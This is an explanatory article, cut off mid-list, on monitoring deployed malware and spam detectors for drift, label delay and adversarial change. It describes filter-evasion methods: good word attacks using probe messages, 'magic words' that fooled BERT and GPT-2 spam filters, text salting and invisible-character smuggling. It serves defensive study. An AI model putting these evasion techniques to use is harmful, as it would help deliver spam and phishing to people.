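# Monitoring deployed machine learning detectors for new malware, spam and unfamiliar inputs

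## Why a released detector meets different data

A machine learning detector is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and benign, using a rule that a computer has learned from past examples. Malware scanners, spam filters and the object recognisers in cars are all detectors. Once a detector is in use, its inputs begin to differ from the examples it learned from. Criminals rewrite their malware, software companies change the platforms that programs run on, and new kinds of vehicle appear on the road. This change is called drift. Monitoring means watching a released detector for drift, and for the errors that drift can cause, early enough to respond. A monitor is any procedure that does this and can raise an alarm.

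### Training, scores and thresholds

To build a malware detector, developers collect files already labelled malicious or benign and turn each file into a list of numbers, its features. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, did this for 1.1 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products. Their features recorded, for example, which Windows functions a program calls, who signed it and which network addresses it contacts. A learning algorithm then chooses a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum, the file's score, is high for the malicious examples and low for the benign ones. The developers pick a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it.

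Lowering the threshold makes a detector flag more malicious files, but also more benign ones. The detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. According to Botacin and Gomes in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, the industry accepts a false positive rate of 1% or less, because customers tend to remove security software that blocks legitimate programs.

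Before release, developers measure both rates on labelled files kept out of training. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, trained a detector on 52 weeks of them and tested it on the following 12 weeks. At the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious files.

To judge how far to trust a flag, an analyst needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged files that are truly malicious. Precision depends on how rare malware is, as well as on the detection and false positive rates. Suppose 1,000,000 files arrive and 1,000 of them are malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 990 of the malicious files and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. Its precision is 990 / (990 + 9,990), or about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and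 benign files, like the main one in EMBER2024, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision on the million-file stream to about 50%, and Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks require even lower false positive rates.

Researchers often combine precision and detection rate into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

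F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The detector above has an F1 of 0.99 on the balanced test set and about 0.17 on the million-file stream, although the detector is unchanged. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, using an artificial dataset in which one class outnumbers the other a hundred to one. On that dataset, a plot of detection rate against false positive rate looks excellent, but precision is too low for many security uses.

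### The assumption behind a test score

A detector's test results predict its future performance only if future files resemble the test files. The usual statistical form of this assumption is that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) points out that this assumption often fails in security, where malware authors earn money by evading detection and change their methods when defences improve.

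A detector can do worse in its first week of use than it did in its test, even if nothing in the world has changed, because the data collected to build and test it may have misrepresented the world from the start. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five Android malware detectors on two respected datasets from the same years, 2014 to 2018, and got consistently higher F1 scores on one of them. The datasets differ in which app markets the files came from, which date counts as an app's date, and how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware (15 in the dataset with the higher scores, 4 in the other). Requiring 15 detections may well select malware that is easier to recognise.

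### Four kinds of change

Write x for an input's features and y for its right label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination of features and label occurs, and drift is any change in it between training and use. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Here P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) is the chance that an input with features x is malicious (or benign). P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) is how common each kind of input is within a class.

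A toy detector for phone apps uses a single feature, whether the app can send text messages, and flags every app that can. The table shows a training month of 1,000 apps and three different months that might follow.

| Month | Texting apps: malicious / all | Other apps: malicious / all | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 90 / 100 | 10 / 900 | 90% | 1.1% | 90% |
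| Covariate shift | 9 / 10 | 11 / 990 | 45% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Label shift | 9 / 20 | 1 / 980 | 90% | 1.1% | 45% |
| Strict concept drift | 50 / 100 | 50 / 900 | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |

In the covariate shift month, far fewer apps can send texts, perhaps because phone makers have restricted the permission. P(y|x) has not changed, so nine in ten texting apps are still malicious, as are one in ninety of the others. The rule is still the best one available for that feature, but the share of malware it catches has halved because more of the remaining malware never sends texts. Real detectors also have imprecise rules wherever training examples were few, and a covariate shift can push traffic into those regions. According to *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers after such changes, only a classifier that was already the best possible avoids this problem.

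Label shift is a change in how common each class is. In that month, malware has become ten times rarer, but malicious and benign apps each look the same as before. The detection rate and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision halves, by the same arithmetic as in the million-file stream. P(y|x) also changes, because a texting app is now probably harmless. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes this overlap between label shift and changes in P(y|x) in its formal definitions. A change in P(y|x) alone therefore does not prove that malware looks any different.

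Under strict concept drift, the right label for a given input changes. The table's last month has as many texting apps and as many malicious apps as the training month, but 40 malicious apps have stopped sending texts and 40 harmless ones have started, so the old rule is wrong far more often. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour) that looks exactly like harmless software in the features the detector uses.

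The table has no row for new classes because their effect depends on the detector's features. Suppose a new malware family mines cryptocurrency on people's phones. A detector that names families cannot identify it correctly, because the family is not on its list. The toy detector has the right label, malicious, but no feature that would reveal mining, so it labels miners that send no texts as harmless. If it also had a feature for processor use, the same miners might be out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. New families appear routinely. Joyce and colleagues counted 75 families in the 12 test weeks of EMBER2024 that had at least ten files each and no example in the training data.

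Security papers commonly call all four "concept drift". Barbero and colleagues do so because it is hard to work out how much error each kind causes, and Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) do so in *ADAPT* for the same reason. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a general review, also applies the term to any change in P(x, y).

Some of the disagreement is about more than terminology. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that drift in malware affects only the inputs, which would make all of it covariate shift. Alam and colleagues instead say that evolving malware changes the relationship between features and labels. Much of this disagreement probably depends on what x contains. If x were a program's complete code, the correct label would seldom change, because the complete code largely determines whether the program is malicious. But a detector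 works from a summary of the code, and two programs with the same summary can deserve different labels.

### Where labels come from and why they come late

All of these measures need correct labels. Human analysts can supply good ones, but they work slowly. *TESSERACT* (2018), a paper on testing malware detectors fairly over time, repeats an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. Miller and colleagues cite a figure of more than 300,000 files a day arriving at one vendor, McAfee. Companies also run files in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that records what a program does, but files have to queue for those too. Spam filters can use reports from users, which cost little to collect but include the users' mistakes.

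Malware researchers mostly label files by votes among the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious if at least five engines without known business ties flag it, and benign if no engine flags it in a rescan at least 30 days after its first appearance. They discard files that fall in between. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than deployment, where a detector has to judge doubtful files too. Arp and colleagues warn against removing files with uncertain labels from test data.

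Antivirus engines can keep changing their verdicts on a file for a long time. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 new files daily for more than a year. Over half of the changes in verdict reversed the next day. From day 50 to the end of the study, only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine. Requiring a minimum number of engines to flag a file before labeling it malicious makes the label more stable, but some engines' verdicts are so strongly correlated that they are not independent evidence.

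Most early labels that turn out to be wrong are "benign". Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% gained five or more detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost that many. *Maat* (2020) points out that VirusTotal rescans a stored app only when a user requests it, so corrections are not automatic. It also reports that the accuracy of fixed voting thresholds fluctuated within four months. *SEED* (2026), a method for retraining malware detectors, tests waits of 1, 3 and 11 months before storing new files for repeated training. The label delay is the time between an input's arrival and a trustworthy label for it.

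Ignoring label delay makes a detector look better than it is. Miller and colleagues trained a new model every week and compared two sets of training labels. With the labels available at the time, the models caught 72% of malware at a 0.5% false positive rate. With labels from scans made months afterwards, they appeared to catch 91%. The later labels include the correct label for the first specimen of a new attack, and recognising that first specimen is the hard part. In practice, label delay also leaves users less protected. Botacin and Gomes replayed a stream of Android apps and counted each missed threat again for every period in which it stayed undetected. By that count, label delay increased users' exposure by about half on average.

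### Why the detector's own output cannot reveal its misses

Labels arrive slowly, and watching the flags can't replace them, because a missed file gets the same "benign" verdict as a harmless one. In the earlier stream of 1,000,000 files, the detector raised 10,980 flags and missed 10 malicious files. If the number of malicious files doubles to 2,000 while the detection rate drops to 49.5%, the detector again flags 990 malicious files, along with 9,980 benign ones. That makes 10,970 flags, ten fewer than before, and precision is still about 9%. Even analysts who checked every flag would not notice that the number of missed files had risen from 10 to 1,010.

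Finding those misses requires labelling files that the detector let through. About one in 980 of them is malicious, so a team that labelled 80 at random each day would find a miss about every twelve days. Second opinions from other products are of limited help. EMBER2024 contains 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal flagged at first.

### Three questions for a monitor

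People who monitor a detector can ask whether a particular input is unfamiliar, whether the inputs as a whole have changed, and whether accuracy has fallen, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

A detector can stay accurate when it meets an unfamiliar file or when the stream changes. For example, a hobbyist might upload a harmless program written in an obscure language. It resembles nothing in the training data, but the detector correctly passes it, and one odd file in a million does not change the stream. A large campaign might triple a well-known malware family's share of the traffic. This changes the stream, but every file is of a familiar kind, and the detector catches the family as reliably as before. The strict concept drift month in the table is the dangerous case, because the detection rate falls from 90% to 50% while exactly 100 of 1,000 apps can send texts, as in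 training. Neither a check on single apps nor a comparison of the two months' inputs would find anything.

Measurements on real malware also show a loose connection between shifts in the data and a detector's performance. Alam and colleagues tracked how far each month's apps had moved from the training data in two Android datasets, Drebin and APIGraph. The distances grew in both and were larger in Drebin, but F1 followed them more consistently in APIGraph. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) had no record of when drift had occurred in the six malware families they studied, so they checked their drift measures separately against falls in accuracy and against shifts in the data.

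Users care about the detector's accuracy, but measuring it directly requires labels that may not arrive for months. A monitor can check individual inputs and the stream as a whole on the day the files arrive, but how closely those checks track accuracy has to be established for each detector.

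## How spammers adapt to filters and how filters keep up

Spam filters get labels sooner than malware scanners do. Millions of people read the mail a filter delivers, and some report the spam in it. But spammers get feedback quickly too, because anyone can open an email account and see whether a test message reaches the inbox. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that researchers generally treated spam as a fixed set of texts to sort, when real filters face a changing stream. Much of that change is a reaction to the filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that the usual methods for coping with drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

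### How a filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter, the standard type in the early 2000s, starts from the proportion of mail that is spam and adjusts it for each word in the message. The adjustment is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail:

P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product, over all words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

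The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other within each class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each word has a weight, positive if it is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. Here are four words with invented frequencies:

| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Weight (log base 10) |
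| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refinance | 4% | 0.1% | 40 | +1.6 |
| free | 20% | 4% | 5 | +0.7 |
| agenda | 0.5% | 5% | 1/10 | −1.0 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | 1/4 | −0.6 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam exceed 10 to 1, which is a total weight above 1. A message containing "refinance" and "free" has odds of 200 to 1 (a total of 2.3), so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda", the odds fall to 20 to 1. If the spammer also adds "attached", they fall to 5 to 1 and the filter delivers the message, with the loan offer intact. (Some versions also make small adjustments for absent words, which the example leaves out.)

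In the notation of the previous section, the spammer has changed P(x|y) for spam, which now contains office vocabulary. None of the words is new to the filter, so a check for unfamiliar vocabulary would find nothing.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this contest as a game in which both sides have gains and losses. In their main experiment, a spammer gains 20 units for each spam message delivered and loses 1 unit for each word added, which represents the harm that padding does to the sales pitch. Adding up to about 20 words is therefore worthwhile if they get the message delivered. The filter gains 1 unit for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocks.

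These payoffs determine the filter's threshold. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. A higher penalty lets spammers get through with fewer changes to their messages. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds have to exceed 500 to 1, and the loan offer in the table would get through with no disguise.

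The spammer does best to make the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the least effort, or to leave the message unchanged if that effort would exceed the value of delivery. If the spammer can only add words, the best ones to add first are those with the most negative weights.

A filter can take advantage of this thrift. A spammer who pays for every word stops as soon as the message would get through, so disguised spam ends up just below the threshold, and removing any one of the added words would push it back above. The loan offer with "agenda" and "attached" fits this description, since without either word the filter would block it. When a message x′ arrives, the adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues works out which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

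P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. With the penalty at 10, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the simulated spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the adversary-aware filter missed 93. The adversary-aware filter did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, though the ordinary filter missed 408. Anticipating the spammer also reduced false positives slightly, from two to none in the word-adding case. A spammer who can disguise a message would not send obvious spam, so a message that looks like obvious spam is more likely to be innocent.

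Ordinary differences between collections of mail hurt the filters much less than this deliberate attack did. When Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on the mailing list and tested them on a separate collection of 1,431 emails, the filters performed only slightly worse than when trained on that collection.

The game's main weakness is its assumptions about what each player knows. The simulated spammer knows every weight in the filter but does not know that the filter is designed to anticipate the attack, while the filter is given the spammer's costs. Real spammers would presumably notice that their disguises had stopped working. In a simulation of repeated rounds, the two sides never reached a stable outcome, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. Spammers overused the good words, retraining made those words suspicious, spammers dropped them, and the next retraining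 made them good again. An old trick can therefore work again once a filter's training data no longer contains it.

### Good word attacks

Spammers can find words that help their messages get past a filter without knowing the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Maximum entropy chooses all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

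Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained such words. Words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could collect those without any access to the filter. A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better still by sending test messages. The spammer starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter only just blocks it. Next, the spammer adds dictionary words to this message one by one, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. A longer version of this method ranks the good words by strength.

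| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing public texts with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing words until enough work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing and ranking words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But it was easier to fool once the spammer could send test messages, because training had given a few words very large weights. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist an attack.

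Retraining worked well in the one scenario that Lowd and Meek tried. They added up to 100 of the ranked good words to each spam message, stopping once it got through. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less. They retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages that included disguised spam, giving those messages extra weight, and tested them on another 5,000. Both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

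That result is probably optimistic. The disguised spam in the test used the same word lists as that in the retraining data, and the spammer had no chance to respond to the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek also chose the extra weight that worked best on test data. They called the experiments preliminary and said that the benefit depends on filters retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

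Filters built on language models have a similar weakness. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) trained two such models, BERT and GPT-2, which missed about 1% of the spam in a collection of Enron emails. Inserting a few "magic words" or sentences early in a message could stop the models from flagging any spam, but later insertions had less effect. *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, July 2026) reported that text salting, a padding trick from the 2000s, had fooled an AI mail filter.

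Spammers can also hide telltale words from a filter by putting invisible characters inside them. The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes a campaign that used this trick, in which a filter might read "funding" as "fun" and "ding" while the recipient saw nothing odd. Microsoft's detections of the trick jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million on one day in February 2026. They reached 2.5 million within four more days and fell sharply in mid-May. These counts include only messages that matched Microsoft's signatures, so the fall could mean that spammers gave up on the trick or that they found a variant the signatures did not match.

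### User reports as labels

Clicking "report spam" on a delivered message is evidence that the filter missed spam, and moving a message out of the spam folder is evidence of a false positive. Filter owners use this feedback to retrain and monitor their filters, but it is noisy. Lowd and Meek set their filters to a 10% false positive rate on the Hotmail labels, which would be intolerable in a real inbox. They attributed part of the 10% to the labels themselves, because users mislabel messages by accident or on purpose and disagree about what spam is.

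The clicks also cover only part of the mail. CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026) reports that the Russian mail provider Yandex 360 puts doubtful messages in the spam folder, where users can retrieve them, but blocks messages outright when its filter rates them as certain spam. Users can't click "not spam" on a blocked message, so wrongly blocked mail produces no label. Labels are also incomplete for messages the filter misses, because, as Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) notes, someone has to notice the failure and take the trouble to report it. Recipients are probably least likely to report the most convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

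Reports also arrive late, since people read their mail in batches. TREC, a series of research contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how much this delay hurts filters. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes running each filter twice through four collections, which held 163,641 messages in total. The filter received the correct label immediately after each verdict in one run and after a random delay in the other. The delay averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection, to imitate a user who is several days behind.

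Cormack measured each filter by the chance that it gives a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. For the filter that did best with immediate labels, delaying the labels raised this chance from 0.03% to 0.19%. A different filter did best with delayed labels, at 0.11%. Nearly every filter did worse with the delay, and Cormack saw little sign that filters were learning from the messages still waiting for labels. Both runs assumed a user who labels every message correctly, so real users' reports would presumably help less.

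But short delays in getting labels were not disastrous, and a filter can sometimes go a long time without new ones. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* contains all 75,419 messages that one server received between April 8 and July 6, 2007. In one TREC test on these messages, filters got labels for only the first 10,000. A University of Waterloo filter misclassified 0.12% of the spam and 0.63% of the legitimate mail over the whole stream. This is good evidence that spam in general did not change much that spring, at least on that server. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because no spammer was sending test messages to the Waterloo filter.

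The amount of spam can change faster than its content. Cormack concluded that the 2006 mail was no harder to filter than the 2005 mail, yet one private mail source received three times as much spam as a year before. Another received about 50% more than in 2003–2004, with hardly any change in legitimate mail. Such a change in the proportion of spam is called label shift. If spam triples and the filter's detection rate stays the same, three times as much spam reaches the inbox.

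### False reports

Attackers can also send false reports. A spammer who controls many accounts can mark their own messages as "not spam" or report a rival's newsletter as spam. These false labels can distort the monitor's counts and, if they enter the training data, damage the next version of the filter.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) described how Facebook dealt with such reports by giving reporters a reputation and limiting the rate of reports. For example, if a report from a user with a good record counts as 1 and a report from a new account counts as 0.05, an attacker needs 20 new accounts to match one trusted user. But this weighting also discounts honest complaints from new users, and an attacker who takes over an established account probably takes over its good record as well.

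Reports are more useful when combined with other evidence. To find accounts infected with malware, Facebook looked for users who sent many messages that a classifier flagged as suspicious and whose friends marked many of those messages as spam.

### The cycle of attack and response

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. In the attack phase, nobody has noticed the campaign. In the detect phase, the system has detected it but has no working response yet. In the defense phase, the response works. In the mutate phase, the attackers notice the response and look for a way around it. Facebook tried to get a working response in place sooner and to make attackers take longer to recover.

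One phishing campaign on Facebook began with a small set of accounts that sent links to a fake page. Some recipients typed in their passwords there, and the attackers used the stolen accounts to send more messages. The system detected the campaign in its eighth hour, after its volume had begun to grow exponentially. Volume fell as Facebook returned the stolen accounts to their owners.

When a campaign can grow this fast, releasing a classifier quickly may matter more than making it more accurate. Stein and colleagues would rather release one with a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. The trade-off is probably less extreme for mail providers, because email campaigns don't usually spread through stolen accounts this way.

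To slow attackers' recovery, Facebook chose features that are hard to change. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but sending it from different internet addresses requires a network of hijacked computers. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, this amounts to relying on features that the attacker is penalized heavily for changing. Facebook also hid its responses by letting a suspected phishing account see its own messages while the intended victims could not. This should frustrate the test-message procedure of Lowd and Meek, at least when the attacker checks for delivery only from the sending account.

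Facebook checked its classifiers with holdout groups. For a small group of users, it took no action on flagged items and watched what the users did. If a classifier flags friend requests as unwanted and the holdout users reject most of them, the flags are mostly right. This method measures precision without asking anyone for a label, but it exposes some users to spam. Because it checks only flagged items, it cannot measure the detection rate.

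### Early signs of a new campaign

A campaign is a set of messages that one sender or group distributes for one purpose. Grouping messages into campaigns lets a provider apply what it learns from one message to the rest. It may also let a monitor detect a new campaign before any single message looks suspicious.

The simplest sign is a burst of near-duplicates. A program can find them by splitting each message into overlapping runs of, say, three words and comparing the runs. "Your parcel is waiting at our depot" contains five such runs. If a spammer changes "depot" to "office", the two versions share four of their six distinct runs, so the program groups them. If the spammer writes "We are holding a package for you" instead, the new message shares no runs with the original. Stein and colleagues found that this kind of matching worked well against chain letters, which at times reached 1–5%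 of all communication on Facebook within minutes. They attributed this to chain letters not being designed to evade detection in the way phishing messages are.

Bursts also come from harmless sources such as newsletters and delivery notices, so alarms based on volume alone will often be false. Spammers can also avoid bursts. Yandex 360 told CNews that spammers who once sent hundreds of thousands of emails in minutes were, in the first half of 2026, splitting them into small batches spread over the day. The company says it now relies more on the sender's reputation, the message's content and its links. It didn't give batch sizes, but it reported that malicious emails blocked during processing rose 73% in a year, while total mail rose 12%. Yandex credits better detection, but an increase in malicious mail would also raise the number blocked, and phishing was up 45%.

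Another sign is the report rate, the number of spam reports divided by the number of messages delivered. A raw count of reports is harder to interpret because it rises when people receive more mail overall. It also falls when the filter blocks more of a campaign, since people cannot report messages they did not get. Small batches weaken the report rate as a signal too. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports a spam message. A campaign that delivers 100,000 copies gets about 100 reports. If the spammer splits the campaign into 200 differently worded batches of 500, and the provider cannot link them, each batch gets half a report on average, and about 60% of the batches get none.

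A new sending domain or link can be a sign of spam before anyone reads the message. Yandex 360 treats links it has not seen before as a sign of new spam. Facebook counted how often each link had appeared in the past hour, updating the counts within 15 milliseconds, and calculated once a day how many different users had posted it. But honest businesses also register new domains, and attackers can use old ones. Stein and colleagues observed that stolen accounts were worth more to attackers than fake ones because people already trusted them.

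Current phishing exploits trust in the same way. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested ten full email security products and one open-source product in the third quarter of 2026. They describe phishing from authenticated or plausible senders, with links to pages that could look harmless to an automated scanner. The threat appeared only after redirects or checks on the visitor's browser, so a provider that scans the link on delivery may miss it. Yandex 360 can recheck a suspicious message after delivery when new information about the threat becomes available, but the recipient may have already clicked the link.

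### Spam written by language models

Large language models make it easy to reword spam, and spammers use them heavily. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) summarises a study by the email security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained detectors of AI-written text and ran them on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the final month, the detectors classified 51% of the spam as AI-written. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

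Nobody can be certain whether a person or an AI wrote a particular email, so the researchers assumed that people wrote nearly all emails sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used those emails to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. This method is sensible, but if people's writing style changed after 2022, perhaps because they picked up habits from AI text, the detectors' false positive rate may have changed too.

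The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they conveyed about as much urgency. Some were reworded versions of a single message, and rewording defeats a comparison of three-word runs. The researchers concluded that attackers mostly use AI to polish their writing rather than to change their tactics. In a statement from Columbia Engineering, the study's lead author said better writing makes spam harder to detect. The study did not measure this, and it cannot show how many AI-written emails got through because it used only emails that Barracuda had detected.

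Tests that do measure misses are mostly small or artificial. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) used language models to rephrase existing phishing emails and found that filters, including Gmail's and the open-source SpamAssassin, missed more of them afterwards. This suggests that wording still matters to these filters, but a test of rephrased old emails leaves out much of what a provider knows about a live campaign, such as the sender's history. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo on 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. According to Teesside University's summary, a separate classifier based on writing style reached 96% accuracy, but the dataset was small and came from a single language model.

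A better test would vary the wording and the other evidence separately. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) built a dataset for this purpose in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, with 23,100 variants that language models generated from real emails. They had two large language models act as filters, first with only the subject and body of each email, then with the sender, links and attachments as well. AI clearly writes a large share of spam, but for now it is much less clear how much extra spam reaches inboxes as a result.

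Filter owners use language models too. Cloudflare, which filters email for companies, uses them to sort unwanted mail by type, so that analysts can spot a growing type before customers report many misses. Cloudflare trained a separate classifier for one type, which imitated sales offers, and customers' reports of missed emails of this type fell from 965 a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 a day in the fourth. The company says they fell by a further two-thirds in early 2026. The classifier may well have caused the fall, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many such emails attackers sent in each quarter, so a drop in attacks could explain part of it.

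## How malware changes and how fast detectors lose accuracy

Malware takes more effort to change than spam, which can be reworded in seconds, because the altered program still has to work. Even so, malware changes quickly enough that a detector can miss more than half of it within a few years if nobody retrains it. Estimates of how fast detectors lose accuracy vary widely, partly because studies use different malware and partly because they set up their tests differently.

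### How malware and harmless software change

New malware families appear all the time, and most stay small. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families in the EMBER2024 benchmark. Twelve of them supplied about a third of the malicious files, and 3,124 had five files or fewer. Families also disappear. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, including malware from 1,380 families. Only ten of those families appear in every year it covers before 2025.

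Malware developers keep surviving families changing by adding functions, moving to new servers and rewriting the parts that antivirus products recognise. Many also use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small loader that restores the original when someone runs it. A detector that examines the packed file without running it extracts mostly the loader's features. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing what it does, for example by renaming functions or scrambling text. Haque and colleagues cite SoumniBot, an Android trojan that garbles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Neither packing nor obfuscation proves that a program is malicious, because ordinary companies use both to protect their software from copying.

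Malware authors can also test a program against antivirus products before releasing it, much as spammers send test messages. They can use VirusTotal, but it shares uploads with antivirus companies, so careful criminals have a reason to test elsewhere. Because authors hold back the versions that current products catch, new malware is harder to detect than a random sample of possible malware would be.

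Benign software also changes, but for more ordinary reasons. Google adds and retires Android functions, and developers adopt new tools for advertising and tracking how people use their apps. If benign apps start using a function that was once typical of malware, a detector's false positive rate can rise.

### New families and changed families

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023, *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*) studied Android apps from 2014 to 2018 to find out which of these changes harms detectors most. They kept only the five largest malware families, trained a detector on the first six months and tested it on each later month.

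For every test month, they also trained two comparison detectors using data nobody would have had in time. They added half of that month's apps to the training data for one detector, and only the malicious apps from that half for the other. They then tested all three detectors on the remaining half. If the extra malware improves the results, the original detector lacked information about that month's malware. Any further improvement from adding the benign apps means it also lacked information about those.

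The benign apps made little difference, but the malware made a large one, mostly because of two families. Dnotua was absent from the training months and appeared in large numbers around the start of 2017. Airpush was in the training data, but its later versions looked different.

Chow and colleagues then trained a separate detector on each family's early samples, together with benign apps, and tested it on all the later malware:

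| Family in the training data | Later samples of that family caught | Later Dnotua samples caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revmob | 100% | 0% |
| Dnotua | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 1.1% |
| Airpush | 51.4% | 0.2% |
| Kuguo | 36.8% | 1.2% |

Training on the other families was almost useless for detecting Dnotua, but training on six months of Dnotua samples was enough to catch nearly all the rest. A new family can therefore cause a severe loss of accuracy, but the loss can be repaired quickly if someone notices the family and labels some samples. Airpush is a more persistent problem because old samples of it became a poor guide to new ones, so a detector would need newly labeled samples from time to time.

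Oddly, a detector trained on early Dowgin samples caught 93.7% of later Kuguo samples, far more than the detector trained on early Kuguo samples did. The two families may share code, or antivirus companies may not separate them cleanly when assigning names. Either way, a detector trained on a related family can still catch a family that has changed a lot.

Dnotua was so hard to recognise because the original detector gave very little weight to two features that most Dnotua samples shared. Nearly nine in ten contained the web address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tracking tool, and about as many started a background service. Tag Manager's address also appeared in 39% of benign apps, so it was not an obvious warning sign. Revmob stayed easy to catch because the strongest clue to it, the address revmob.com, stayed the same for years.

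Adding early Dnotua samples to the original training data greatly improved the detector's results over the whole period, but F1 still dipped in some months. Chow and colleagues do not say what percentage of the loss each family caused, and they left out the small families. Their results also depend on what the dataset's collectors happened to download, so a surge of Dnotua in the data may not match an equal surge on people's phones.

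### Three rules for an honest test

Researchers commonly test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle all their files, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. If the files include Dnotua, some samples will almost certainly land in the training parts. The detector is then never tested on Dnotua as a new family, the situation that caused so much trouble in the experiment above.

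*TESSERACT* set out three rules to prevent this and similar mistakes:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
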